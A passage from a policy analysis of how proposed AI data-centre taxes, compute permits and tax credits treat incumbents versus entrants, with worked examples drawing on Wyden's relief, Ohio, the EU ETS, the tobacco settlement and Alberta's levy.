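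If Congress announces a cut-off date in advance, firms will rush to buy chips and data centres before it, and those with the most cash can buy the most. A date in the past prevents the rush, but it does not exempt what firms bought between that date and the law's passage.

### Wyden's relief for pre-2024 assets

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff chose a past cut-off date for their receipts tax. Their August white paper would give "all but the largest actors" a tax reduction on each data centre equal to the share of its assets that entered service before 2024. In their example, a data centre has $1 million of assets that entered service in 2023 and $4 million in 2025, so its tax falls by 20%.

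The staff chose the date because the construction boom took off at the end of 2023, so owners of older assets did less to cause it. The reliance argument would not lead to the same date, because a firm that bought chips in early 2025 had little more warning of this tax than one that bought them in 2023. The neocloud with the fixed-price contract would get no relief.

The staff would calculate the old share using "unadjusted basis", an asset's original cost with nothing taken off for wear. A chip from 2022 would therefore count at its full purchase price even if it were now almost worthless.

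*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, describes the relief as an exemption for pre-2024 data centres, but the staff's rule is narrower. If a firm filled a 2023 building with new chips, exempting the whole site would free all of its receipts from the tax. Under the staff's rule, the firm would still pay tax in proportion to the cost of the new chips.

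It is unclear whether the October draft keeps the relief. The Senate Finance Committee did not mention it when announcing the draft, nor did Mayer Brown in its summary. The calculations below apply to the August version.

### How old assets can shelter new receipts

Write *O* for the original cost of a data centre's pre-2024 assets, *N* for the cost of its newer assets, *R* for its yearly receipts and *t* for the tax rate. The tax is

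*t* × *R* × *N* / (*O* + *N*)

Suppose first that every dollar of assets earns the same amount, say $1 a year. The data centre in the staff's example then has receipts of $5 million, and a 3% tax with the 20% reduction comes to $120,000. An entrant that owned only the $4 million of new assets would earn $4 million and also pay $120,000. The relief therefore exempts exactly the receipts from the old assets, and new investment is taxed at the full rate whoever makes it.

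New chips usually earn much more per dollar than an old building or ageing chips, though. Suppose a data centre has $1 billion of old assets that earn $250 million a year and $4 billion of new assets that earn $4.75 billion. The 20% reduction exempts $1 billion of its $5 billion in receipts. Only $250 million of that comes from the old assets, so the reduction also exempts $750 million earned by the new ones. The owner pays 3% of the remaining $4 billion, or $120 million. An entrant with the same $4 billion of new assets pays 3% of $4.75 billion, or $142.5 million.

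The gap on the next purchase is much smaller. Each extra dollar of new assets brings in $1.1875 of receipts, and 80% of that, or $0.95, is taxable. The purchase also reduces the old assets' share of the total, which makes another $0.20 of the data centre's existing receipts taxable. (The taxable fraction rises by *O* / (*O* + *N*)² for each extra unit of *N*. Here that is 1/25 for each extra $1 billion, which on $5 billion of existing receipts is $0.2 billion.) The tax on the next dollar is therefore 1.15*t*, compared with 1.1875*t* for the entrant.

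More generally, if *s* is the old share of assets, *o* is what a dollar of old assets earns and *n* is what a dollar of new assets earns, the tax on the next dollar of new assets is

*t* × [*n* − *s*² × (*n* − *o*)]

The formula squares the old share, so the discount is large at a site that is still mostly old but shrinks quickly as the owner adds new equipment. The table uses the same earnings per dollar and 3% tax.

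| Old share of the data centre's assets | Yearly tax on the next $1 million of new assets |
|---|---|
| 100% | $7,500 |
| 50% | $28,600 |
| 20% | $34,500 |
| None (an entrant) | $35,600 |

For a data centre that has already expanded a lot, the relief is mostly a yearly sum of cash and does little to make further growth cheaper. But the owner of a site with only old assets pays about a fifth of what an entrant would on its first new chips.

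The effect can also go the other way. A firm that built a cheap data centre with a large grid connection in 2010 may now earn more per dollar spent on that building than on its latest chips. The relief then exempts less income than the old assets earn, so the discount on new purchases becomes a small surcharge.

### Expanding an old site

Public Citizen warned the committee about companies that expand existing facilities to get around the in-service date. Under the staff's rule, new assets count as new wherever they are, so these companies could reduce their tax this way but not escape it completely.

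Suppose a firm has an old data centre with $1 billion of assets that earn $250 million a year, and it wants to add the $4 billion of new assets from the earlier example. If it builds them on a separate site, it owes nothing on the old data centre and $142.5 million on the new one. If it adds them to the old site and officials treat the result as one data centre, it owes $120 million. Expanding the old site therefore saves the firm $22.5 million a year, a saving unavailable to an entrant with no old site to expand.

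Congress could prevent this by treating a large addition as a separate data centre. It could also base the reduction on the share of receipts that the old assets earn, although many data centres sell computing on a mix of old and new chips under one contract without recording which chips were used.

The relief also gives owners a reason to keep old equipment. If the firm scrapped its $1 billion of old assets, its tax would rise from $120 million to $142.5 million, even though its receipts would fall by $250 million. It would do better to keep running them, even at a loss of up to $22.5 million a year. The staff do not say whether idle machines would count towards the old share. If they did, the firm could keep the old machines switched off and still get the relief.

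### Chips wear out but buildings remain

The relief shrinks as firms replace their chips, but it may never disappear. Suppose a firm opened a data centre in 2023 that cost $300 million for land, buildings, power and cooling, and $700 million for chips. All of these assets predate the cut-off, so the firm owes nothing at first. In 2028, it replaces all the chips for $1.2 billion. Assets from before the cut-off then make up $300 million of the $1.5 billion total, or 20%.

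If the data centre then earns $1 billion a year, the firm owes $24 million, while an entrant with the same chips in a new building owes $30 million. The staff propose no end date for the relief, so this gap could last for decades. US tax law lets firms depreciate computers over five years and commercial buildings over 39, but it does not let them depreciate land. Relief that ended after five years would cover most of the useful life of a 2023 chip without giving the landowner a permanent advantage.

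The staff also do not say whether the relief would continue after a firm sells an old data centre. If it ended on sale, the building would be worth more to its current owner than to an entrant, so fewer buildings would be sold. If it continued, an entrant could get the relief by buying the building, but the seller would charge more for it. A saving of $6 million a year for 20 years is worth about $59 million today at an 8% interest rate, and the price could rise by up to that amount.

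Entrants could also rent space in an old building. The staff's rule has no stated ownership requirement for the assets in a data centre, so a tenant that operates the data centre might be able to count its landlord's building. The landlord would then probably ask for higher rent.

### Leaving out the largest firms

The white paper does not define "the largest actors." The $25 billion asset test is part of the separate rules for companies that supply their own computing, though Congress could use the same threshold here.

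Denying the exemption to the largest firms stops hyperscalers from using their older data centres to reduce the tax. In the example with $5 billion of receipts, a hyperscaler would pay $150 million, or 3% of its receipts, the same rate as the entrant. A second-tier incumbent that has old data centres but is small enough to keep the exemption would pay $120 million, or 2.4%.

The beneficiaries would include companies that rented out data-centre space before the AI boom and older software firms with their own clouds. Many neoclouds are too young to have much pre-2024 equipment. The rule could therefore reduce the hyperscalers' lead over their nearest competitors but make it harder for new firms to catch up with those competitors.

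It would also create a notch. Suppose a company has just under $25 billion of assets, 40% of them old at every site, and $20 billion of receipts. A 3% tax would be $600 million before relief, so the relief would save the company $240 million a year. If the asset limit were $25 billion, its next large purchase would end all of that relief. But a hyperscaler that bought the company would lose the relief too, making the takeover less attractive. Congress could keep this deterrent to takeovers and soften the notch by reducing the relief gradually as a company grows.

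### Ending bonus depreciation for new construction only

Wyden's plan would also spare earlier buyers by withdrawing bonus depreciation "on a new-construction, go-forward basis", so firms that have already used it would keep what they saved.

Deducting the full cost at once is valuable because the tax saving comes sooner. A profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips and deducts the full cost immediately saves $210 million in federal tax that year, at the 21% corporate rate. If it had to spread the deduction equally over five years, it would save $42 million a year. The total saving would be the same, but the company would have $168 million less cash in the first year. At 8% interest, the delay would cost it about $29 million, so a later buyer in effect pays 2.9% more for its chips.

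The national estimates follow the same pattern. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Senator Warner's bill on bonus depreciation would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but be losing money by 2034, because firms would then be taking deductions they would otherwise have taken years earlier. They put the ten-year total at $29.9 billion, within a range of $17.5 billion to about $46.6 billion that depends on how many data centres count as AI data centres and how many earn the green-building rating that would exempt them.

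Among later buyers, repealing the deduction would cost profitable companies the most. A start-up with no taxable profit would lose less because it cannot use a large deduction in the year it buys its chips. Repeal would put later buyers at a disadvantage to earlier ones, but it would also narrow an advantage that hyperscalers have over loss-making firms.

The wording of the rule could matter more than the cut-off date. The staff's paper would deny bonus depreciation to assets that "build and supply a new data center". Read literally, this would let the owner of an existing data centre keep the full deduction on replacement chips. That owner would be about $29 million better off on its next $1 billion of chips than an equally profitable company fitting out a new building. Unlike relief for chips a firm already owns, this would make an incumbent's next chip cheaper.

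Warner's bill avoids the problem because it covers any property used in an AI data centre, including new chips in an old building. Wyden's October draft may also avoid it, since Mayer Brown describes the congressional proposals, including Wyden's, as generally excluding property used in data centres.

How earlier buyers are treated also depends heavily on the date chosen. Congress had been phasing out bonus depreciation, and a firm could immediately deduct only 40% of the cost of most equipment that entered service in 2025, according to Steptoe's *Summary of Significant Provisions of the House Tax Bill*. A new law then restored the full deduction for property that entered service after 19 January 2025, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*.

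| When the chips entered service | Relief from the receipts tax (August paper) | Share of cost deductible at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yes, except for the largest firms | 80% |
| Early January 2025 | No | 40% |
| From 20 January 2025 until repeal | No | 100% |
| After repeal, in a new data centre | No | Only the ordinary yearly share |

Firms that bought at the height of the boom, including the hyperscalers, therefore get the best depreciation treatment, even though the staff chose the 2024 date to put more of the burden on those who caused it. A government could recover some of this benefit by taxing the chips themselves, but it would then be taxing purchases that Congress had encouraged with a tax break only a year or two earlier.

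The Cato Institute considers the immediate deduction allowed by bonus depreciation neutral treatment, not a subsidy, because a slower deduction makes investment more expensive than other business spending. On that view, repeal would penalise later buyers instead of ending a favour to earlier ones. The gap between the two groups would be the same size, but the remedy would be to restore the deduction for everyone.

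The October draft's rule on private real estate investment trusts also spares existing holdings. A trust must get at least 95% of its income from approved sources such as rent, and rent from a newly acquired large data centre would no longer qualify. According to Cato, this would effectively prevent private trusts from buying large data centres. Trusts that already own them would face fewer bidders if they sold, but also fewer new competitors for tenants.

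### Ohio's long contracts

Ohio has made promises to particular companies about their future purchases, which can protect them more than an exemption for equipment they already own. The state exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on equipment and construction materials. This tax exemption cost almost $1.57 billion in one year, nearly 12 times what officials first expected, according to the Cincinnati television station WCPO.

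Substitute House Bill 646, which Ohio lawmakers unveiled in 2026, would reduce the exemption for new projects from 100% to 50%. Projects that are on former industrial land and can supply their own power could get a 75% exemption. The change would not affect companies with existing contracts, such as Meta, Google and Amazon. State Senator Kent Smith, a Democrat, says that those contracts last for decades and that even a full repeal would not affect 76% of the market.

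Smith's 76% figure is uncertain because WCPO gives no calculation for it, and "the market" could mean the number of data centres, their electricity use or the value of their tax exemptions. If it means the value of the exemptions, the three companies' contracts protect about $1.19 billion of the $1.57 billion. Halving the exemption for everyone else would recover about $190 million, or 12% of the cost. The state would collect less than that at first, because the bill spares every company with an existing contract, not only those three. Even if 76% is too high, most of the revenue would therefore have to come from projects that do not exist yet.

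The advantage for contract holders could be large. At an illustrative sales tax of 7%, a company starting a new project under the 50% exemption would pay $35 million in tax on $1 billion of chips. A company whose contract covers the same purchase would pay nothing, and it would save again each time it replaced its chips. How much this helps it expand depends on which sites the contract covers. If the contract covers only one site, the company would need a new deal to build elsewhere. If it covers all the company's data centres in the state, the company could expand anywhere in the state more cheaply than an entrant.

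Ohio cannot easily cancel these promises, because the US Constitution restricts state laws that impair contracts. But it could tax the same companies in another way, as Virginia did when it kept its sales tax exemption and added a charge on electricity. The Ohio bill would create separate electricity rates for data centres so that they cover the costs they cause. However, it would also let the state's utility regulator consider grandfathering existing electricity contracts, which could give established data centres a second advantage.

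Politics also favours existing owners. Ohio's legislature voted to end the exemption in its last budget, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. House Speaker Matt Huffman says an override is no longer practical, partly because labour unions oppose it. He seems willing to accept a 50% exemption, though he considers 75% too high.

### Evidence from older rules

Air pollution law has the longest record of governments treating old assets more lightly than new ones. The economist Robert Stavins reviewed that record in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). He explains that stricter standards for new plants give owners a reason to run old ones for longer, which can leave pollution higher than if there were no rule at all. He says such rules are popular because fitting pollution controls in a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and because existing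 owners can lobby, whereas firms that might enter in future cannot.

The best-known example is New Source Review, a US permit programme that began with changes to the Clean Air Act in 1977. Existing power stations and factories were exempt from its strict standards unless their owners made a "major modification". James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012) studied coal-fired power stations after the government began to enforce this rule more strictly. They found that owners cut investment at the plants most likely to lose their exemption, but they found no clear effect on emissions. The cut in investment therefore did not necessarily lead to the extra pollution that Stavins feared.

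Other studies find slower replacement too. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone (2004) examined factories in New York State from 1980 to 1990 and concluded that the programme discouraged owners from modifying old plants but did little to make owners close them. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) studied 44 electric utilities and estimated that stricter rules for new plants made the utilities' equipment about three years older on average.

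The evidence on entry is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson (2000) looked at US counties that had failed air-quality standards, where new plants faced tougher equipment rules. They estimated that 26% to 45% fewer plants in polluting industries opened in those counties. Some of those plants opened in cleaner counties instead, so the national fall was smaller.

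Stephen Ryan (2012) studied the cement industry, where a few firms dominate each regional market. He found that a 1990 law made it much more expensive to open a plant and reduced the combined benefits to buyers and sellers by at least $810 million. In his model, existing producers gained from the law because they faced fewer new rivals, whereas a calculation that ignored entry would have shown them losing.

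These results apply only partly to AI. A coal-fired power station can run for 50 years, but owners have a strong reason to replace AI chips within several years because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A levy of a few per cent is unlikely to delay replacement by much. It is more likely to affect where firms build, since land and buildings keep their exemption for much longer. The effect on entry may also be weaker than it was for cement, because a new AI developer can rent computing power instead of building a data centre.

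Wyden's relief also avoids the problem that discouraged investment under New Source Review, because an old data centre's owner loses the relief gradually as it adds new chips rather than all at once after a single upgrade. Congress could accidentally create that problem if it responded to Public Citizen's warning by ending the relief for any site that expands. An old data centre with $1 billion of receipts would then owe $30 million a year as soon as its owner added one new rack of servers, and many owners would put off the upgrade. Congress could close the loophole without discouraging upgrades by taxing the addition as a separate data centre.

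## Giving free allowances according to past use or market share

A government can favour established firms by giving them free units in proportion to their past computing use or market share. Under a levy, a firm would pay only for the computing it uses beyond its free units. Under a permit scheme, the government caps total computing and requires a permit, or allowance, for every unit. Existing firms would get most of their permits free, while entrants would buy all of theirs. The main alternative is to auction every permit.

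### The cost of one more unit

Suppose a government caps AI computing at 1,000 units a year and requires a permit for each unit, and that permits sell for $10 million each. In the base year, an incumbent did 80% of all AI computing and a challenger did the other 20%. The government uses those shares to give the incumbent 720 free permits and the challenger 180, and it auctions the remaining 100. A third firm has entered the market since the base year.

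| Firm | Units used this year | Free permits | Cost if the government auctions every permit | Cost with free permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 760 | 720 | $7.6 billion | $400 million |
| Challenger | 190 | 180 | $1.9 billion | $100 million |
| Entrant | 50 | None | $500 million | $500 million |

With free permits, the entrant pays more than a company 15 times its size. The government collects $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and the two established firms keep the other $9 billion.

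But the incumbent's next unit of computing costs as much as the entrant's. To go from 760 units to 761, it has to buy a permit for $10 million. Even when it uses a free permit, it gives up the $10 million it could have earned by selling it. If a unit of computing would bring in only $8 million after the cost of chips and electricity, the incumbent does better to sell the permit. Write *p* for the permit price, *U* for the units a firm uses and *F* for its free permits. The firm pays

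*p* × (*U* − *F*)

and one more unit adds *p* to its costs whatever *F* is, as long as *F* doesn't depend on what the firm does now.

Customers pay higher prices even if most permits are free. Jeremy Bulow, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, gave an example in a 1999 speech. Suppose a few coal companies settle a lawsuit by agreeing to pay $1 for each future ton they sell beyond 80% of their past sales. Each extra ton costs them $1 more, so prices rise by about $1. Their average cost rises by less than 20 cents, and they keep the difference as profit.

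Under a levy, a firm cannot sell its unused free units, so it gives up no revenue by using them. If the incumbent has 720 free units and uses 700, its next unit is untaxed, while an entrant owes $10 million on the same unit. Free units can therefore make expansion cheaper for an established firm than for an entrant until the established firm has used them all.

### Plan A and its auctions

The most prominent 2026 plan for compute permits comes from *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It recommends "Plan A", an international agreement to delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. Countries would cap how many robots and how much computing hardware companies could build. They would auction the permits, which companies could then trade.

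The cap would still allow very fast growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes a limit of quadrupling each year. In 2032, the United States would be capped at 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100s, AI chips released in 2022. A permit for one robot would cost about $200,000.

The plan would pay the auction revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat this as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies would have to buy permits before they built anything. It would spread the income from the machines but not ownership of them.

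If governments gave the permits to current owners instead, the cap would still limit construction, but the public would lose the dividend. Plan A puts the dividend at $45,000 per person in 2032, or about $15 trillion a year if 340 million Americans received it. Owners of existing chips and robots would receive much of that value. This would also work against the plan's aim of having dozens of companies catch up with today's leading developers.

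The effect on concentration would depend on whether governments gave permits to those who own chips or those who use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Developers rent many of the chips they use, and if permits went to owners, the developers' suppliers would receive the permits for those chips. A hyperscaler that competes with developers it rents chips to would then control the permits for those chips as well as the chips themselves.

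The choice between giving each owner a fixed number of permits and giving each a fixed share of them would matter even more. Suppose every chip needs a permit, the cap starts at 1 million chips and quadruples each year, and an incumbent owns 80% of the chips at the start.

| Year | Cap | Incumbent's free permits: fixed number | Incumbent's free permits: fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 800,000 (80% of the cap) | 800,000 (80%) |
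| 2 | 4 million | 800,000 (20%) | 3.2 million (80%) |
| 3 | 16 million | 800,000 (5%) | 12.8 million (80%) |
| 4 | 64 million | 800,000 (1.25%) | 51.2 million (80%) |

A fixed number of free permits soon covers very little of the market, but a fixed share would let the incumbent keep 80% of all permits indefinitely. Entrants that together needed more than the remaining 20% would have to buy from it.

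The same dispute would arise between countries. According to the review of Plan A, the United States would probably object to national robot caps based on how many robots each country already has, because China has more. A per-person cap would instead reduce China's lead.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) also proposes tradable permits, with random audits and penalties that rise with repeated violations. Firms could reduce their costs by investing in safety testing and security. Entrants could qualify for this relief, unlike relief based on past use, but a large developer could spread the cost of a safety team over far more sales.

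### When free permits weaken competition

The incumbent in the first example receives permits worth $7.2 billion. Like a credit for early chip purchases, this extra wealth matters most when rivals cannot easily borrow.

Suppose permits are permanent and an entrant needs $500 million of them. If its investors expect a 15% return, holding the permits costs it $75 million a year. An incumbent whose investors expect 8% gives up only $40 million a year by keeping the same number of permits instead of selling them. An auction would not remove this gap, but it would make the incumbent pay for its permits too, leaving the incumbent less money for chips or price cuts.

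The incumbent's extra money is a greater threat to entrants when entry costs are high. An entrant might have to spend $2 billion training a model before it earns anything. If lenders think the incumbent could use its $7.2 billion to win a price war, they may refuse to lend to the entrant. The incumbent would then keep its position without cutting prices.

Incumbents could also hoard permits to keep entrants out. Suppose an incumbent earns $10 billion a year on its own, but would earn $5 billion if an entrant joined the market and earned $3 billion. The entrant would pay at most $3 billion a year for the permits it needs, while the incumbent would pay up to $5 billion to stop the entrant from getting them. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. Hoarding is less likely when there are several incumbents, because each would prefer that another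 pay to keep the entrant out.

An incumbent can hoard permits whether they are auctioned or given away, but in an auction it must outbid entrants to get them. Under either system, the government could limit how many permits one company may hold and cancel those it doesn't use.

### Permits that follow later output

Free permits have a stronger effect on competition if a firm can earn more of them by growing. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit scheme for inference, the computing needed to run finished models. They would give the permits away because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. They describe two ways to decide how many each company gets:

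- **By past use:** *A* = *γ* × *H*, where *A* is the number of permits, *H* is past use and *γ* is a fraction below 1 that reduces the total.
- **By current output:** *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*, where *O* is output, *B* is a benchmark for how much power each unit of output should need, and *C* is an adjustment for each company.

The paper chooses the output rule and measures output in FLOP, so a larger company gets more permits. It argues that giving OpenAI the same number as a small company such as Harvey AI would be unfair. Regulators could lower *C* to penalise monopolistic behaviour.

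Bornstein and Bedi expect efficient small companies to earn money by selling spare permits. However, only companies above a certain size would take part, so the smallest would receive no permits to sell. Large companies may also be more efficient, because they can design their own chips and keep them in use. If an incumbent needs 20% less power per operation than the benchmark and an entrant needs 20% more, the entrant has to buy permits, and may well buy them from the incumbent.

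The output rule also undermines their proof that the scheme would reduce computing. In their model, a company uses

[*k* / (*a* + *b*)]^(1 / (*k* + 1))

units of computing, where *a* is the ordinary cost of a unit, *b* is the permit price and *k* describes how the company's performance improves with more computing. Free permits don't appear in this formula because the proof treats them as a fixed number. But under the output rule, a company that does more computing receives more permits. If each unit of computing earns a fraction *φ* of the permit it needs, the permit cost per unit falls from *b* to *b* × (1 − *φ*).

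For example, if *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, the scheme cuts a company's computing by 50% when its free permits are fixed. If each unit earns half a permit, the cut is 37%. If each unit earns a whole permit, there is no cut, and companies would still have a reason to save power but none to do less computing.

These figures hold the permit price constant. If the government also enforced a fixed cap, the price would rise until total computing fell below the cap. Entrants could then be worse off than under an auction, especially if the government calculated output as an average of earlier years, as the EU does in its carbon market. An entrant with no record would pay the higher price in full, while an incumbent would earn back part of the cost of each unit through later free permits, so in this case the incumbent's next unit would cost less than the entrant's.

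### The EU Emissions Trading System

The EU Emissions Trading System has used both free permits and auctions. Since 2005, it has required power stations and many factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Power companies received for free almost all the permits they needed between 2005 and 2007, according to *Options to address concerns regarding EU ETS–induced increases in power prices* by Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer.

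Electricity prices rose anyway, because companies could have sold their free permits instead of using them. If a coal-fired power station emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour and permits sell for €20 a tonne, its owner needs €18 more for each megawatt-hour.

The best-known measurements come from Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), who studied Germany and the Netherlands in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*. They estimated that power companies passed on 40% to 100% of the cost of permits, which added €3 to €18 to the price of a megawatt-hour. They concluded that the companies made substantial windfall profits and that auctions might be better.

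The range is wide partly because fuel prices were changing at the same time. Some of the extra profit also did not depend on free permits. A nuclear power station, for example, needs no permits but still sells its electricity at the higher price. An owner of very efficient AI chips could gain in the same way under an auction.

EU governments tried to protect entrants by setting aside free permits for new power stations and factories, and most also took permits away from plants that closed. The permits for new plants reduced the disadvantage of arriving late, but they also affected what companies built. Germany gave a new coal-fired power station about twice as many permits per unit of electricity as a new gas-fired one, which weakened the incentive to choose gas.

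Since 2013, power companies in most EU countries have had to buy their permits, mainly at auctions. Many manufacturers still get free permits based on efficiency benchmarks, because they face more competition from countries without a carbon price. For 2013 to 2020, the EU set aside 5% of all permits for new entrants.

An AI compute scheme would face a similar choice, since some customers could rent chips in another country. However, a fixed number of free permits wouldn't stop a company from leaving, because it could sell them and move. To keep the company, the government would have to make the permits conditional on staying or give more of them as local output rises, which would help incumbents that already produce a lot.

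The comparison with electricity is weaker in other respects. Electricity in a regional market generally sells at one price, while AI models differ in quality, so companies may pass on permit costs less evenly. Demand for electricity also used to change slowly, so a base year stayed roughly accurate for some time. In AI, a base year could be badly out of date before the scheme started. A 5% reserve would run out quickly if many new developers appeared at once.

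Computing hardware also loses value much faster than a power station does. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the fall in chip prices per FLOP at about 30% a year. At that rate, computing capacity that costs $1 today would cost 17 cents in five years, so an incumbent's old chips would not give it much advantage for long. A permanent permit could give it a much longer advantage, because the incumbent could keep using the permit each time it replaced its chips.

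### The US tobacco settlement

In November 1998, 46 US states settled lawsuits with the country's four largest cigarette companies over the health costs of smoking. The companies agreed to yearly payments that rise and fall with their sales. These payments worked much like a national tax, initially about 35 cents a pack.

Bulow explains that smaller companies would have gained a large price advantage by staying out, so the settlement gave them a reason to join. Those that joined within 90 days would pay nothing on sales up to the higher of their 1998 level or 125% of their 1997 level, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*. The settlement measures both levels as shares of the national market. If *f* is the payment per pack, *M* is the number of packs that all companies sell and *s* is the company's current market share, the company pays

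*f* × *M* × (*s* − *s*₀)

when *s* is above the exempt share *s*₀, and nothing otherwise. The exempt share is the higher of the company's 1998 share and 1.25 times its 1997 share.

Liggett, the largest of the smaller companies, sold 322 million packs in 1997. Bulow calculated that Liggett could sell about 400 million a year without paying, an exemption worth roughly $140 million a year at 35 cents a pack. Liggett also threatened not to join the settlement. Philip Morris then paid it $300 million for three declining brands with sales of only $40 million a year. Half of the $300 million was due as soon as Liggett signed.

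Companies that did not join the settlement faced a different charge. The settlement put pressure on each state to pass a law requiring these companies to put money into escrow (an account they could not freely use) for decades, in case the state later sued them. The Cato Institute points out that the rule covered companies that did not exist in 1998. New companies could not get the exemption by joining either, because they had no past market share.

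Bulow argued that the exemption could weaken competition even while small companies grew. The small companies had a strong reason to expand up to 125% of their old share, but much less reason to grow beyond that. The big companies could therefore raise prices without worrying about losing many more customers to them. Klemperer and Bulow (1998) warned in *The Tobacco Deal* that similar settlements could help companies in other industries to collude.

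The largest companies raised the wholesale price of a pack of cigarettes by 45 cents as soon as the states signed, which was more than the new payment. The Cato Institute later reported that pre-tax wholesale prices had risen by nearly 80% since the agreement. That figure includes the settlement payments, so it does not show how much of the increase came from weaker competition.

The big companies were less successful at protecting their market share. They started with 98% of the market, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* reports their share falling steadily after 1997. By 2007, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), major manufacturers were suing to recover $1.3 billion from the states, which they argued had failed to enforce the rules against companies outside the settlement.

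Some of those companies grew through a loophole in the escrow laws. The *Master Settlement Agreement* (R.J. Reynolds, 1998) assigns each state a fixed percentage of the national payments. A company could reclaim any escrow above the amount the state would have received if the company had joined the settlement. A company that sold only in a state with a 2% share and put $10 million into escrow could get about $9.8 million back. States later closed the loophole. The history suggests that entry was sensitive to the charge, because outsiders expanded where they could avoid most of it.

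The decline in the big companies' combined share does not prove that the market became less concentrated. R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson, two of the original four, merged in 2004. A merger like this can raise the HHI even while smaller companies gain customers.

The exemption probably weakened competition among cigarette companies more than a similar one would among AI developers. Smoking was declining, the product hardly changed and the settlement restricted advertising, so companies found it difficult to win customers except by cutting prices. An AI developer can win them with a better model, and few would give up a large market to stay within an exemption worth a few per cent of receipts. Cigarettes were also cheap to make, so the escrow charge could determine whether a company entered the market, whereas the cost of chips and training already keeps many companies out of AI.

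The exemption would also become more valuable as the market grew. Suppose a country has a 3% levy on $100 billion of AI receipts and copies the tobacco rule. A challenger with 4% of the market would pay nothing on a share of up to 5%, saving up to $150 million a year. If the market grew to $400 billion, the same 5% would save it $600 million a year, while an entrant that won an equal share would pay the full $600 million. If the law instead exempted a fixed $5 billion of the challenger's receipts, its saving would stay at $150 million however much the market grew.

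## Crediting other taxes, spending and shares against the levy

A credit for paying another tax or for safety spending is open to companies that enter the market late, unlike relief based on past purchases or market share. But smaller companies often owe too little tax to use such a credit, or cannot afford the spending that earns it.

### Alberta's levy and its tax credit

Alberta's levy starts on 31 December 2026 and applies to computer hardware in grid-connected data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Companies can subtract the levy from their provincial corporate income tax. According to the Canadian law firm BLG (2025), the province chose a hardware levy to bring in revenue early because it has no sales tax and doesn't apply property tax to servers.

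The government's announced 2% levy is charged every year, but on only part of the hardware's cost. Under the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025), 45% of the cost counts for roughly the first three years and 15% after that. A company with $1 billion of hardware (in Canadian dollars) therefore owes $9 million a year at first and $3 million a year later, compared with $20 million a year if the full cost counted.

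The credit is non-refundable, but a company can carry unused credit forward for seven years. The same company owes the levy and gets the credit. It is the "operator", meaning whoever lawfully possesses the equipment, even under a lease.

Alberta's general corporate tax rate is 8%, so a company needs $112.5 million of taxable profit in the province to use $9 million of credit in one year. An incumbent with that much profit would owe $9 million of income tax anyway, so paying the levy instead leaves its total bill unchanged. A challenger with the same hardware and no profit pays $9 million that it would not otherwise owe. The levy therefore works like a minimum tax, because each company pays the larger of its levy and its income tax.

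The profit doesn't have to come from AI. A telecoms company with a long-established business in Alberta could use the credit in its first year of running a data centre, as long as the same corporation owned both. A specialist AI company would have to wait until its data centre made a profit. Ryan, a tax consultancy, warns that some data centres may never earn enough to use the credit.

Many hyperscalers may also struggle to use it. The Government of Alberta's *Levy Administration Technical Discussion* (2025) justified the levy partly because data centres pay little corporate tax in the province. One likely cause is that Canada divides a company's profit among provinces according to its revenue and payroll in each, and data centres employ few people. A hyperscaler without enough Alberta profit would also pay the $9 million but could find the money more easily.

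Once a company has paid the levy, its next $112.5 million of Alberta profit bears no provincial tax. A multinational might also be able to move profit into the province to use this allowance, by charging its foreign affiliates more for computing, within the limits of tax law. A challenger with one data centre can't do this because it has no affiliates to charge.

### What it costs to wait for the credit

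If the challenger pays $9 million today and uses the credit in five years, it gets back the same $9 million without interest. If its investors expect a 15% return, that credit is worth about $4.5 million today, so the delay costs the challenger about $4.5 million, or half of the levy. At the 8% return that an incumbent's investors might expect, the same delay would cost $2.9 million.

On $1 billion of hardware, the challenger would pay $33 million over its first five years. If it raised that money at 15%, it would owe about $55 million by the sixth year, when it would have $33 million of credit to set against its tax. It would need $412.5 million of taxable profit to use all of that credit in one year.

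Read literally, the formula for the seven-year limit also penalises companies that use the credit late. It adds up the levy payments of the current year and the previous seven, then subtracts all the credit the company used in those seven years. Suppose the challenger pays $9 million in 2028 and first uses $9 million of credit in 2035. In 2036, the formula no longer counts the 2028 payment but still subtracts the credit used in 2035, so the challenger loses $9 million of credit from its more recent payments. An incumbent that uses its credit every year avoids this problem. Alberta could fix it by matching each deduction to the oldest unused payment.

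The credit could also encourage takeovers. If the challenger merges with another company, the merged company inherits its unused credit. After three years, the challenger would have $27 million of credit, worth about $13 million to it if it expected to wait another five years to use it. A buyer with $337.5 million of taxable profit in Alberta could use all $27 million at once, so it could offer more for the challenger than the business alone is worth.

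### Refundable and transferable credits

A refundable credit would help loss-making companies, and so would a transferable one, which they could sell to a company that owes tax. The table shows what each version would be worth to the challenger on a $9 million levy payment if the return is again 15% and a buyer pays 90 cents per dollar of credit.

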